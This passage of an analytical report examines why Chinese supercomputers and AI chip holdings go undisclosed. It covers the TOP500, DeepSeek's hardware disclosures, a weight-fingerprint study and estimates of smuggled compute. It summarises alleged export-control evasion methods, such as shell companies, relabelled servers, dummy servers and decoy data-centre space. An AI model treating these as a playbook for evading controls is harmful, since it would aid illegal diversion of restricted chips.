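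The centre's decision not to name the manufacturer is some evidence that fear of further controls still affects what it discloses. Even a Chinese foundry may depend on foreign equipment, materials and spare parts, and naming it would tell US officials whose supplies to restrict. Without that fear, the centre would have had little reason to leave out the detail that would best support its claim to be self-reliant.

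### Permission and public money

LineShine may instead have been entered because its designers did not need permission. Tom's Hardware reports that Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they had no permission to submit their machines. The Next Web adds that someone told him LineShine had no government funding, so its designers felt free to enter it. On this account, the state keeps the machines it funds off the list, and LineShine was not one of them.

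Shenzhen's records strongly suggest that the government played a part. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *深圳市2026年重大项目清单* (2026), the city's list of major projects for the year, includes an upgrade of the supercomputing centre and names the city's science and technology bureau as one of two bodies responsible. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市建设工程规划许可证* (2023), a planning permit for the upgrade's buildings, covers 116,815 square metres of floor space and names the city's science and technology commission as the land user. The state allocated the land, as it does for public projects, instead of selling the right to use it. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, a plan for computing infrastructure, called for 2 exaflop/s of 64-bit supercomputing by 2025, a target that LineShine would meet on its own.

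None of these documents identifies who paid for the processors. The city could have provided the land and buildings while a company financed the machine, or Dongarra's source may have meant that no money came from the central government. It is also unclear how independent the builder is. TOP500 credits the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which Dongarra describes as a company but Lockwood treats as another name for the national centre.

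The need for permission explains who decides whether a system is submitted, but not why they would refuse. A ministry might refuse in order to protect every Chinese centre from new controls, in which case the need for permission and the fear of controls are both part of the explanation. A rule about public money would also not explain why very few new Chinese systems have appeared in recent editions of the list. Most of the Chinese systems listed in 2019 were commercial clusters, whose owners would have been free to keep submitting.

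### Prestige

Shenzhen had a clear motive to publish. Liu (2026), in *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*, quotes the centre's statement that LineShine marked "a historic leap for China's supercomputing sector in overcoming foreign technology restrictions". Shenzhen Government Online publicised the win three days later in *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026), so the entry evidently did not embarrass the city.

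Analysts outside China drew the same conclusion about the motive. Addison Snell, head of the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, said in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) that he was surprised by the decision to submit but not by the speed. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that China hoped to persuade the world that export controls were useless.

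Prestige explains the single entry in 2026 well, but it doesn't explain why OceanLight's owner kept it off the list in 2021. A small cluster brings its owner little attention, and an older flagship doesn't bring much more. OceanLight's estimated Linpack speed of 0.96 to 1.04 exaflop/s would now place it between fourth and sixth. In 2021, it would have been more than twice as fast as the leader, Japan's Fugaku at 442 petaflop/s, and might have been the first machine on the list to pass one exaflop/s, with Chinese-designed processors. China had at least as much prestige to gain then as in 2026, so something must have outweighed prestige in 2021 that had weakened, or no longer applied to Shenzhen, by 2026.

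### Military secrecy

Some of the organisations behind the missing machines have military ties. NUDT is a military university, and MIT Technology Review's *Supercomputing's just become the latest front in the US-China trade war* reports that the Chinese military owns the Wuxi Jiangnan institute. Phytium, a chip designer listed in 2021, worked with CARDC, a research organisation involved in hypersonic weapons, according to reporting reproduced by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021). LineShine's publicised uses are civilian, including climate modelling, drug discovery and brain simulation. This is roughly the pattern outsiders would see if China hid its military supercomputers and published its civilian ones.

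Earlier machines appeared on the TOP500 despite their military uses. NUDT's Tianhe-2 led the list while BIS believed it was being used in work on nuclear explosives, and El Capitan helps to maintain the US nuclear stockpile. Nobody can tell from a Linpack score what other programs a machine runs. Some defence facilities do stay off the list because their work is sensitive, as Andrew Rohl, director of Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, told Liu. Such secrecy could explain why a particular machine is absent, but not why NUDT's designs appeared until 2018 and then stopped, or why ordinary commercial clusters disappeared too.

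The record best fits a decision by officials above the individual centres, who weighed the prestige of an entry against the risk of new controls for everyone. If Dongarra's guess is right, they would have had a foreign foundry to protect in 2021. By 2026 they had a machine that could take first place, and less to lose by submitting it. If the next Sunway or Tianhe flagship appears on the list once a Chinese factory makes its chips, the case for fear of sanctions as the cause becomes much stronger, but if it doesn't, military secrecy or a standing ban becomes more likely.

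### The call for controls on CPUs

LineShine's publication immediately gave cautious owners a reason to stay silent. That week, Goodrich called for stronger US controls on the export and manufacture of CPUs for the Chinese market. The Next Web quotes him calling their lighter treatment "a loophole in the current regulations". The United States had focused its controls on GPUs and similar AI chips, but LineShine, the Shenzhen machine, had just ranked as the fastest on the list using only CPUs.

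The loophole is limited. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that designers increasingly build AI circuits into CPUs, and that some of these chips already need an export licence as a result. The LX2 has such circuits, which multiply matrices.

New controls on CPU exports would do little harm to LineShine, which doesn't use imported processors, but they would hurt Chinese companies that still buy from Intel and AMD. Controls on manufacturing could reach further, to any Chinese designer that relies on a foreign foundry and perhaps to the factory that makes the LX2. A ministry would have to weigh these losses even if the Shenzhen centre didn't have to.

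By the end of November 2026, the US government had not adopted Goodrich's proposal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule that took effect on 19 November, describes tighter controls on already restricted classes of advanced chip and on the companies that design and make them. Goodrich's proposal shows that a TOP500 entry can prompt calls for wider controls even when the machine contains no restricted US chips and its owner is already on the Entity List. But one researcher's proposal is weak evidence that publishing leads to sanctions.

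### LineShine as AI hardware

First place on the TOP500 does not make LineShine one of the world's largest AI machines. On HPL-MxP, a benchmark that solves the same kind of problem as Linpack but does most of the work at lower precision, it came fourth:

| Machine | Linpack (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
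| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |

The other three machines have GPUs, which gain far more speed than LineShine's CPUs when the precision drops.

Dongarra's report gives LineShine's peak as about 40 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second, equal to about 20,000 H100 equivalents. Its 16-bit peak is 11 × 10¹⁸, or about 11,000 H100 equivalents. Microsoft's Eagle, which ranks seventh with a quarter of LineShine's Linpack speed, has about 14,400 H100s. By peak speed, LineShine is therefore the larger AI machine at 8-bit precision, but Eagle is larger at 16-bit.

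Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's installed AI compute exceeds 15 million H100e. LineShine would be about 0.14 per cent of that. China's industry ministry puts the country's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaflop/s, according to Global Times. If the ministry counts capacity in 16-bit arithmetic, as Shenzhen's computing plan does, LineShine accounts for about 0.4 per cent of the Chinese total.

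Most of the large AI clusters are American, and their owners rarely submit them to the Top500 either. Five US cloud companies held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Eagle is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a cloud company. Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, cited by Reuters, found in 2025 that Colossus, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's xAI, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Goodrich said LineShine would not make the top five if the cloud companies entered their systems, though he was presumably thinking of AI work rather than Linpack.

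US companies don't risk sanctions under their own government's export controls, so they must have other reasons for staying off the TOP500. Rohl mentioned both economic reasons and sensitivity. A full Linpack run can occupy a machine for hours, as LineShine's did, and a cloud company could rent out that time or use it to train a model. The same reasons would apply to Alibaba or Tencent. On its own, a Chinese AI cluster's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that its owner fears sanctions.

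## How Chinese companies conceal the AI chips they hold

A company's reasons for not disclosing its AI chips are easier to infer from how it obtained them than from its absence from the TOP500. A Chinese company that bought chips before the United States banned their export has broken no law, but one that obtained the same chips afterwards may need to hide how it got them. The table groups the chips available to Chinese companies by origin.

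| Origin of the chips | Status under US law | What the holder could lose by disclosing them | Evidence of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before a ban (A100, A800, H800, H20) | Lawful | Future purchases, if the rules tighten | Weak, since several companies have named theirs |
| Diverted after a ban (H100, Blackwell) | Supplied illegally | Its suppliers | Strong motive, but mostly anonymous accounts |
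| Huawei chips with parts made by TSMC | Supplied illegally | Huawei's intermediaries | Strong for the original purchase, weak for later owners |
| Made in China | Disputed, because the factories use US equipment | The factory's equipment supplies | Owners advertise the chips, but makers hide production |
| Rented in foreign data centres | Mostly lawful until November 2026 | Access to the data centres | Weak |

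### Lawful stockpiles and rented chips

Chinese companies bought many Nvidia chips while US rules allowed it. By mid-2022 the hedge fund High-Flyer, which later founded the AI developer DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s, according to a Financial Times report cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS adds that only four other Chinese companies had that many. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips. In the year before BIS banned those too, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, although some of that was for chips with little use in AI.

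Publicizing lawful chip purchases could hurt Chinese companies by prompting tighter export rules, even though new rules would not take away the chips they already own. Former US officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the A800 and H800 were undermining its controls, but did not act until October 2023. A company that publicized a large lawful purchase in those months would have given officials a reason to act sooner. There is little direct evidence that this fear has kept companies quiet. Nvidia's accounts had already shown the scale of the trade, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, have publicly named the H800 as their training chip.

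Companies that rent chips abroad face a similar risk. Nvidia is allowed to ship Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to countries such as Malaysia, and some Chinese companies use data centres there remotely, according to Mahadik's *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*. The Wall Street Journal reported that one Malaysian project for ByteDance would have about 36,000 Blackwells and cost more than $2.5 billion. Until BIS introduced its remote-access rule in November 2026, a company that announced such a rental would have drawn attention to a gap in the controls. The rule shows that the risk was real, but it doesn't show that the risk kept companies quiet, because cloud customers everywhere seldom announce how many chips they rent.

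### Diverted chips and Huawei's TSMC dies

Companies have a much stronger motive to stay silent when disclosure would expose a breach of US law. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee on 8 April 2025 (Hendrix and Lennett, *Transcript*, 2025), Gregory Allen applied this argument to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained its V3 model on H800s. Allen, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, said that Nvidia's H100 has never been legally available in China and that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may not buy it either. If DeepSeek admitted to using H100s, he argued, it would be "confessing to activity illegal under U.S. law".

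Allen's argument shows that DeepSeek's claim to have used H800s is weak evidence, though not that DeepSeek lied. A company with diverted H100s would make the same claim as one that really used H800s. If both were certain to make it, the claim should not change anyone's estimate of which kind of company DeepSeek is. Leaving out the hardware can be more informative, because a company with lawful chips can name them safely, while one with diverted chips has to lie or omit them. If some companies would rather omit the facts than lie, an omission makes diversion more likely, but only slightly, since companies also omit hardware details for commercial reasons.

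The evidence of large-scale diversion is stronger than the evidence about any one buyer. According to Allen, journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks in 2024, and each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Until then, Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 legally and had little reason to pay smugglers.

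Huawei obtained chips by concealing that it was the buyer. It designs its Ascend chips but doesn't make them, and US rules have kept it from ordering from TSMC since 2020. Allen testified that Huawei nevertheless used shell companies to order dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, and that TSMC made a strategically significant quantity of them. In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B.

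Huawei can name its chips because the name "Ascend 910B" doesn't reveal who made the die. Disclosing a sales total would be riskier, because analysts would subtract their estimate of how many dies Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, could have produced and attribute the rest to TSMC. Companies that buy Ascend chips have also had a legal reason for caution since May 2025, when BIS warned that using certain Ascend models anywhere in the world could breach US rules.

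### Chips made in China

Few Chinese owners seem to have heeded that warning, and many advertise their domestic chips. The AI company Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei chips, and Alibaba later announced a data centre with 10,000 chips of its own design, according to Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI*. The Shenzhen government publicised a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs used for post-training, which is further training after a model's main run, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), published the next month, names Huawei's hardware in its title and may describe the same work.

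Chipmakers have more to hide than chip owners do. Allen told Congress that SMIC was already breaking US law by making 7-nanometre chips with US equipment. Industry sources told him that SMIC had obtained more of this equipment by buying unused machines from two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, in a deal completed in early 2025. Those companies had bought the US tools after assuring the suppliers that they would make only less advanced chips and had no connection with Huawei. With the extra equipment, SMIC expected to process 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025.

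If Allen's sources are right, a published figure for Ascend output could lead US officials to look for equipment that SMIC should not have. The sources are unnamed, and neither the sale nor the assurances to suppliers have been established. Allen's account is consistent with the fact that the Shenzhen centre has not said who made LineShine's processors.

### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a company whose disclosures became less complete. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2023 that High-Flyer had 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. In its V3 paper of December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training used 2,048 H800s and 2.788 million GPU hours. Outsiders could calculate from these figures that training took roughly 57 days, or about 1,361 hours per chip, if all the chips ran throughout.

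There is good reason to believe the V3 figures. The industry analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of DeepSeek's techniques make the best use of chips with slow connections between them, which is the H800's weakness. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less need to develop them. This doesn't prove DeepSeek's claim, because the same techniques would also run on an H100.

Allen was more doubtful about the rest of DeepSeek's hardware. He cited the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, which claimed, based on anonymous sources, that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. The V3 run used about 3 per cent as many chips. DeepSeek could therefore have told the truth about V3 while holding thousands of illegally supplied H100s. Both those H100 holdings and Chinese media reports that DeepSeek trained its next model, R1, on H100s remain allegations.

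In December 2025 The Information, citing six people familiar with the matter, alleged that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips that dealers had diverted to China from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, Nvidia had no evidence of the "phantom data centers" described in the report but would follow up any information it received. Nvidia also told The Information that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to Daily Sabah. The following month, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) repeated its allegation that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips.

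In February 2026 a senior US official claimed that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used US chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official was anonymous and would not explain how the government knew, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. These claims are still allegations, and the official and The Information's sources can't be treated as independent of each other because the government may have spoken to some of the same people.

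DeepSeek released the V4 models in April. The training set-up section of DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the learning rates, batch sizes and amount of training data, but no chip model, chip count or chip hours. Elsewhere in the paper, the company says it tested one piece of software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but it does not connect either to the training run. Leaving hardware out of the training section fits the official's prediction only loosely, because a company can do that without removing anything from the model.

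### The Blackwell fingerprint

V4's published weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, appear to have kept a trace of the chips used. The evidence comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, self-published on 12 November 2026. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers generated from a single starting value, or seed. Their order depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores of the relevant type, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training overwrites most of these numbers but leaves some rows almost untouched, so DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for those that would reproduce the surviving rows.

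The results matched Blackwell chips for both V4 models and for four models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. DePue then ran the test on physical chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, while an H100 reproduced none, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. The method's results also matched the developers' statements for all 24 models whose training hardware was public. The technical evidence is strong, but by mid-November no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

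The fingerprint identifies only the chips that generated the starting numbers. NDTV Profit's *The Mystery Of 445 Rows* points out that a developer could have rented a Blackwell machine abroad for that step and trained the model elsewhere. The developer could also have lawfully rented Blackwells for the whole run. DePue's results therefore don't show whether DeepSeek was hiding diverted chips or a legal rental. They do show that if DeepSeek tried to remove every technical sign of US hardware, it missed one.

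DePue's method is also limited in V3's case because it identifies the Hopper generation but can't tell which Hopper chip was used, the H100, H800 or H200. A company that lawfully holds H800s can therefore attribute a Hopper fingerprint to them, even if some of the work ran on diverted H100s.

### Hardware disclosure in model papers

No one appears to have systematically counted how often Chinese developers name their training hardware. The closest substitute is DePue's list of 11 models from the four companies whose newest models matched Blackwell. He notes that developers disclosed H800s for three of the five models that matched Hopper (V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5), but he notes no such disclosure for any of the six that matched Blackwell. This could happen if companies named lawful chips and kept quiet about restricted ones. It could also happen if companies had become more secretive in general,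 because the models that matched Blackwell are also the newer ones. DePue chose these companies because their hardware had changed, and 11 models are too few to establish a trend across the industry.

US developers often disclose no more about their chips than Chinese companies do. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the hardware, training compute and model size, citing competition and safety. Developers that publish their weights have tended to reveal more. Meta said it trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, and Nvidia named its GB200 in a paper on one of its models. DeepSeek's silence about V4's chips is unusual for DeepSeek but not for a leading AI company. The V4 paper is otherwise far more detailed than OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

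That detail allows a rough estimate of what DeepSeek left out. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token. The active parameters are the weights the model uses for a given token, and a token is a word or part of a word. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and learned from 33 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about

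6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Unemployment Labs divides this by the speed of a Blackwell chip, assuming that training used 35 per cent of the chip's capacity and lasted two to three months. The best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. Because DeepSeek has not published a chip count for V4-Pro, the highest plausible figure is eight times the lowest. Even an exact count would cover only the chips used in one training run, not all the chips DeepSeek holds.

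### Commercial secrecy and pressure from Beijing

Competitors can use a company's chip count to estimate how much computing power it has for experiments, how fast it can train a new model and how many users it can serve. That is enough reason for US companies to withhold the count, but commercial secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the change at DeepSeek, which was already competing with those companies when it published its V3 figures. DeepSeek may have become more cautious as it became famous.

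Chinese companies may also keep quiet about their Nvidia chips because Beijing is pressing them to buy Chinese ones instead. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told AFP that DeepSeek's choice of chips would signal China's progress towards self-sufficiency in AI, Daily Sabah reported. If DeepSeek needed smuggled Nvidia hardware for its V4 model, admitting it would embarrass Beijing and give Washington evidence of the smuggling.

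A company that feared either the US or the Chinese government would advertise its Huawei chips and leave out its Blackwells. If it had bought Nvidia chips legally, admitting to them would be safe in Washington but embarrassing in Beijing. Moonshot disclosed using H800s for Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026, months after Beijing had restricted imports of the H20. This suggests that US law was the greater concern, but Moonshot is only one company, and Beijing may object less to old chips than to new purchases.

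DeepSeek's next model, V5, could better test whether commercial secrecy explains the company's silence about the chips used to train V4. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites industry sources who say the company plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Commercial secrecy will look like a poor explanation if DeepSeek publishes the type and number of Ascends, and a more likely one if it leaves them out again.

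### What Chinese companies disclose anyway

Despite these motives, several Chinese companies have talked publicly about their chips. In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had already bought enough chips to train several more generations of models. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that in the same month Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, called limited chips and computing resources "the most severe problem". These statements could both be true, since a company can have enough chips to train its own models but too few to rent to customers. But neither executive gave a number that an inspector could check, and Lau had investors to reassure, while Wang was describing the harm done by US controls.

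Companies that sell shares to the public have less choice about what they disclose. Zhipu and MiniMax both reported their spending on computing before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, a year after BIS had added Zhipu to the Entity List. An outsider can't turn these figures into a chip count without knowing the price, the type of chip and how much of the computing the company rents.

Public tenders can be more specific. In 2024 Reuters identified ten Chinese organisations, including universities and research institutes, whose tender documents showed they had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips after the rules tightened in late 2023. These buyers were apparently not trying to hide their purchases. Buying the chips was legal in China, and a university with no foreign business has little to fear from US penalties. Allen's argument about confession therefore applies mainly to companies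 that need US suppliers, foreign customers or foreign data centres.

US officials use Chinese procurement records, which gives buyers a reason to publish less. In its January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP cited research based on Chinese military procurement records as part of its case against DeepSeek. BIS had used Sugon's own public statements in the same way in 2019. A Chinese university could leave the chip model out of its next tender without any harm to itself, and outsiders would then lose one of the few public records that connect a named buyer with a specific chip.

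## Estimating the chips that nobody declares

Outside estimates of China's AI chip holdings start with sales, because the largest sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Epoch AI estimates legal sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage, as described in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The sellers' accounts also include smuggled chips, but as sales to buyers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Analysts use criminal charges, press investigations, online advertisements and customs records to find these chips, and then have to guess how many the sources miss.

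US export law gives sellers little reason to find out where their chips end up. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist point out that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. A company that has done the minimum checks is therefore safer knowing no more. BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what the bureau can investigate inside China.

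### Epoch AI's table of alleged cases

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power smugglers had physically moved into China by the end of 2025. Epoch started with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The table groups the smaller cases and adds their legal status as of November 2026.

| Company or person | Chips | H100e | Basis or legal position |
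|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea; a co-founder denies the charges |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | US criminal investigation; no charges announced |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Charges in Singapore |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | Charges in Singapore |
| Three brokers ("Mike", "William" and Leslie Zhou) | 9,200 | 9,200 | Press reports |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
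| Four others | 2,070 | 1,750 | Indictments or press reports |
| Published total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The rows don't add up exactly because most of the figures are rounded. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89 per cent of the H100e total. Their share is so large partly because many of their chips were B200s, a Blackwell model, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100e.

Supermicro is a US company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Prosecutors have charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, an employee and an outside contractor with smuggling about $2.5 billion of servers to China, according to Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Prosecutors allege that the group ordered the servers through a front company in Southeast Asia, had them relabelled and forwarded to China, and filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to hide the scheme. Supermicro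 is not a defendant and says it is cooperating. About 5% of what it earned in 2024 and 2025 came from the alleged front company, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

The prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers that reached China, all in April and May 2025, but they say "most" of the front company's servers went there. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

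Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 as smuggled. ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) cites a later Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed legally rented computing power in Malaysia to Alibaba, and that some of its servers then went to a technology company in Shanghai in breach of US controls. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

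Governments have struggled to settle the question even with access to the sites. US and Singaporean officials did an end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025, but *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, in Business Today, describes a US statement that announces no charges. Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that the hardware left his country. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Megaspeed said on 12 November 2026 that it had hired a US law firm to count all its chips, but it did not disclose how many it owns.

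The Singapore cases also remain unproven. The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* lists five people charged, including Li Ming and Aperia's former chief executive. The newest defendant's companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia. At the usual eight chips per server, they would hold 7,336 chips, which is consistent with the 10,000 that Epoch's table attributes to Aperia.

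### From known cases to a total

To get from the alleged cases to all smuggling, Epoch AI makes two corrections. It reduces the alleged amount to allow for false reports and for chips that never reached China, and then divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has become public:

smuggled compute = (alleged compute × share that is real and arrived) ÷ detection rate

Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chips. Epoch's median estimate is about 25 per cent, based partly on estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects detection to be easier than for drugs, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments through the records. Its main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent.

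A simplified version of the calculation uses the middle of Epoch's range for each large case: three-quarters of the Supermicro chips (106,000 H100e), half of the Megaspeed chips (55,000) and all the others (30,000). Epoch assumes about 80 per cent of reporting is accurate, which leaves about 150,000 H100e. The table changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Known and arrived (H100e) | Estimated total (H100e) | Undetected (H100e) |
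|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,350,000 |
| 25% | 150,000 | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 50% | 150,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 190,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values for each uncertain input. The median is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simplified table spans almost the same range, so nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the guess about detection.

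The method is also very sensitive to individual cases. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, each newly alleged chip adds four to the total, itself and three assumed to have gone undetected. If Megaspeed's inventory cleared the company, the simplified estimate would fall by nearly 180,000 H100e. A large discovery could also mean that investigators were detecting a larger share of the smuggling, in which case the analyst should raise the detection rate instead of multiplying the new case by four. A single rate may not suit cases of every size, because a scheme that accounts for 5 per cent of a public company's revenue is probably easier to notice than a broker moving a few hundred chips.

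### Estimates from the resale market

Epoch AI checked this figure against a second estimate, based on dealers in China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers advertise them and talk to reporters. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers online and spoke to 25 of them. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers.

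Most of the inputs for 2024 come from Grunewald and Fist's model for CNAS, which assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through dealers, which would bring the total for all smuggled chips to about 146,000. Dealer sales would be under 8,000 chips with both inputs at the bottom of their ranges and 1.8 million with both at the top.

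The resale method gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90 per cent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines this with the estimate from known cases, which it weights more heavily, to get 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would account for most of China's AI compute.

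Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In one of the two routes they modelled, small dealers buy chips through shell companies. One buyer reportedly ordered 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian shell company with its own website, while a broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to satisfy any inspectors from Nvidia. The chips reportedly went to China some weeks later.

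In the second route, a real cloud company in Southeast Asia buys chips in bulk, diverts 40 to 99 per cent of them to China and keeps the rest for its customers. Grunewald and Fist estimated only about a 20 per cent chance that this route operated alongside the first in 2024. If all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, the company diverted 37 per cent of its imports, just below that range.

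The same paper includes a rough check from online shops. It reports 132 Chinese listings for restricted chips, and the stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The paper warns that some listings were probably fake and that the largest deals would not appear online, so the check is better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

### ChinaTalk's supply and demand estimates

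Smuggling is only part of the total. In 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of all the AI compute available to Chinese users, and both came to about 2.8 million H100e. Aqib Zakaria's supply estimate, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds four sources, shown here from the widest range to the narrowest:

| Source | Low (H100e) | Median (H100e) | High (H100e) | High minus low | High ÷ low |
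|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 3.0 |
| Smuggled | 193,500 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 | 1,151,500 | 7.0 |
| Chinese designs, mainly Huawei | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 | 540,000 | 2.0 |
| Bought legally from abroad | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 | 175,000 | 1.4 |

The estimate for rented compute has the widest range in absolute terms, and the estimate for smuggled chips has the widest range relative to its size. Zakaria based the figure for rented compute on known projects, including a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Malaysia, and applied a multiplier to account for projects he had not found. He doubts that Chinese developers can use distant data centres for large training runs, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes a company that trained in Malaysia by carrying its data there on hard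 drives.

ChinaTalk gives a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for the total. The ends of this range are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones, so it covers the case where all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out, and a rough calculation gives a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million. But the errors may well be related, since a Chinese company that can't smuggle chips has more reason to rent them.

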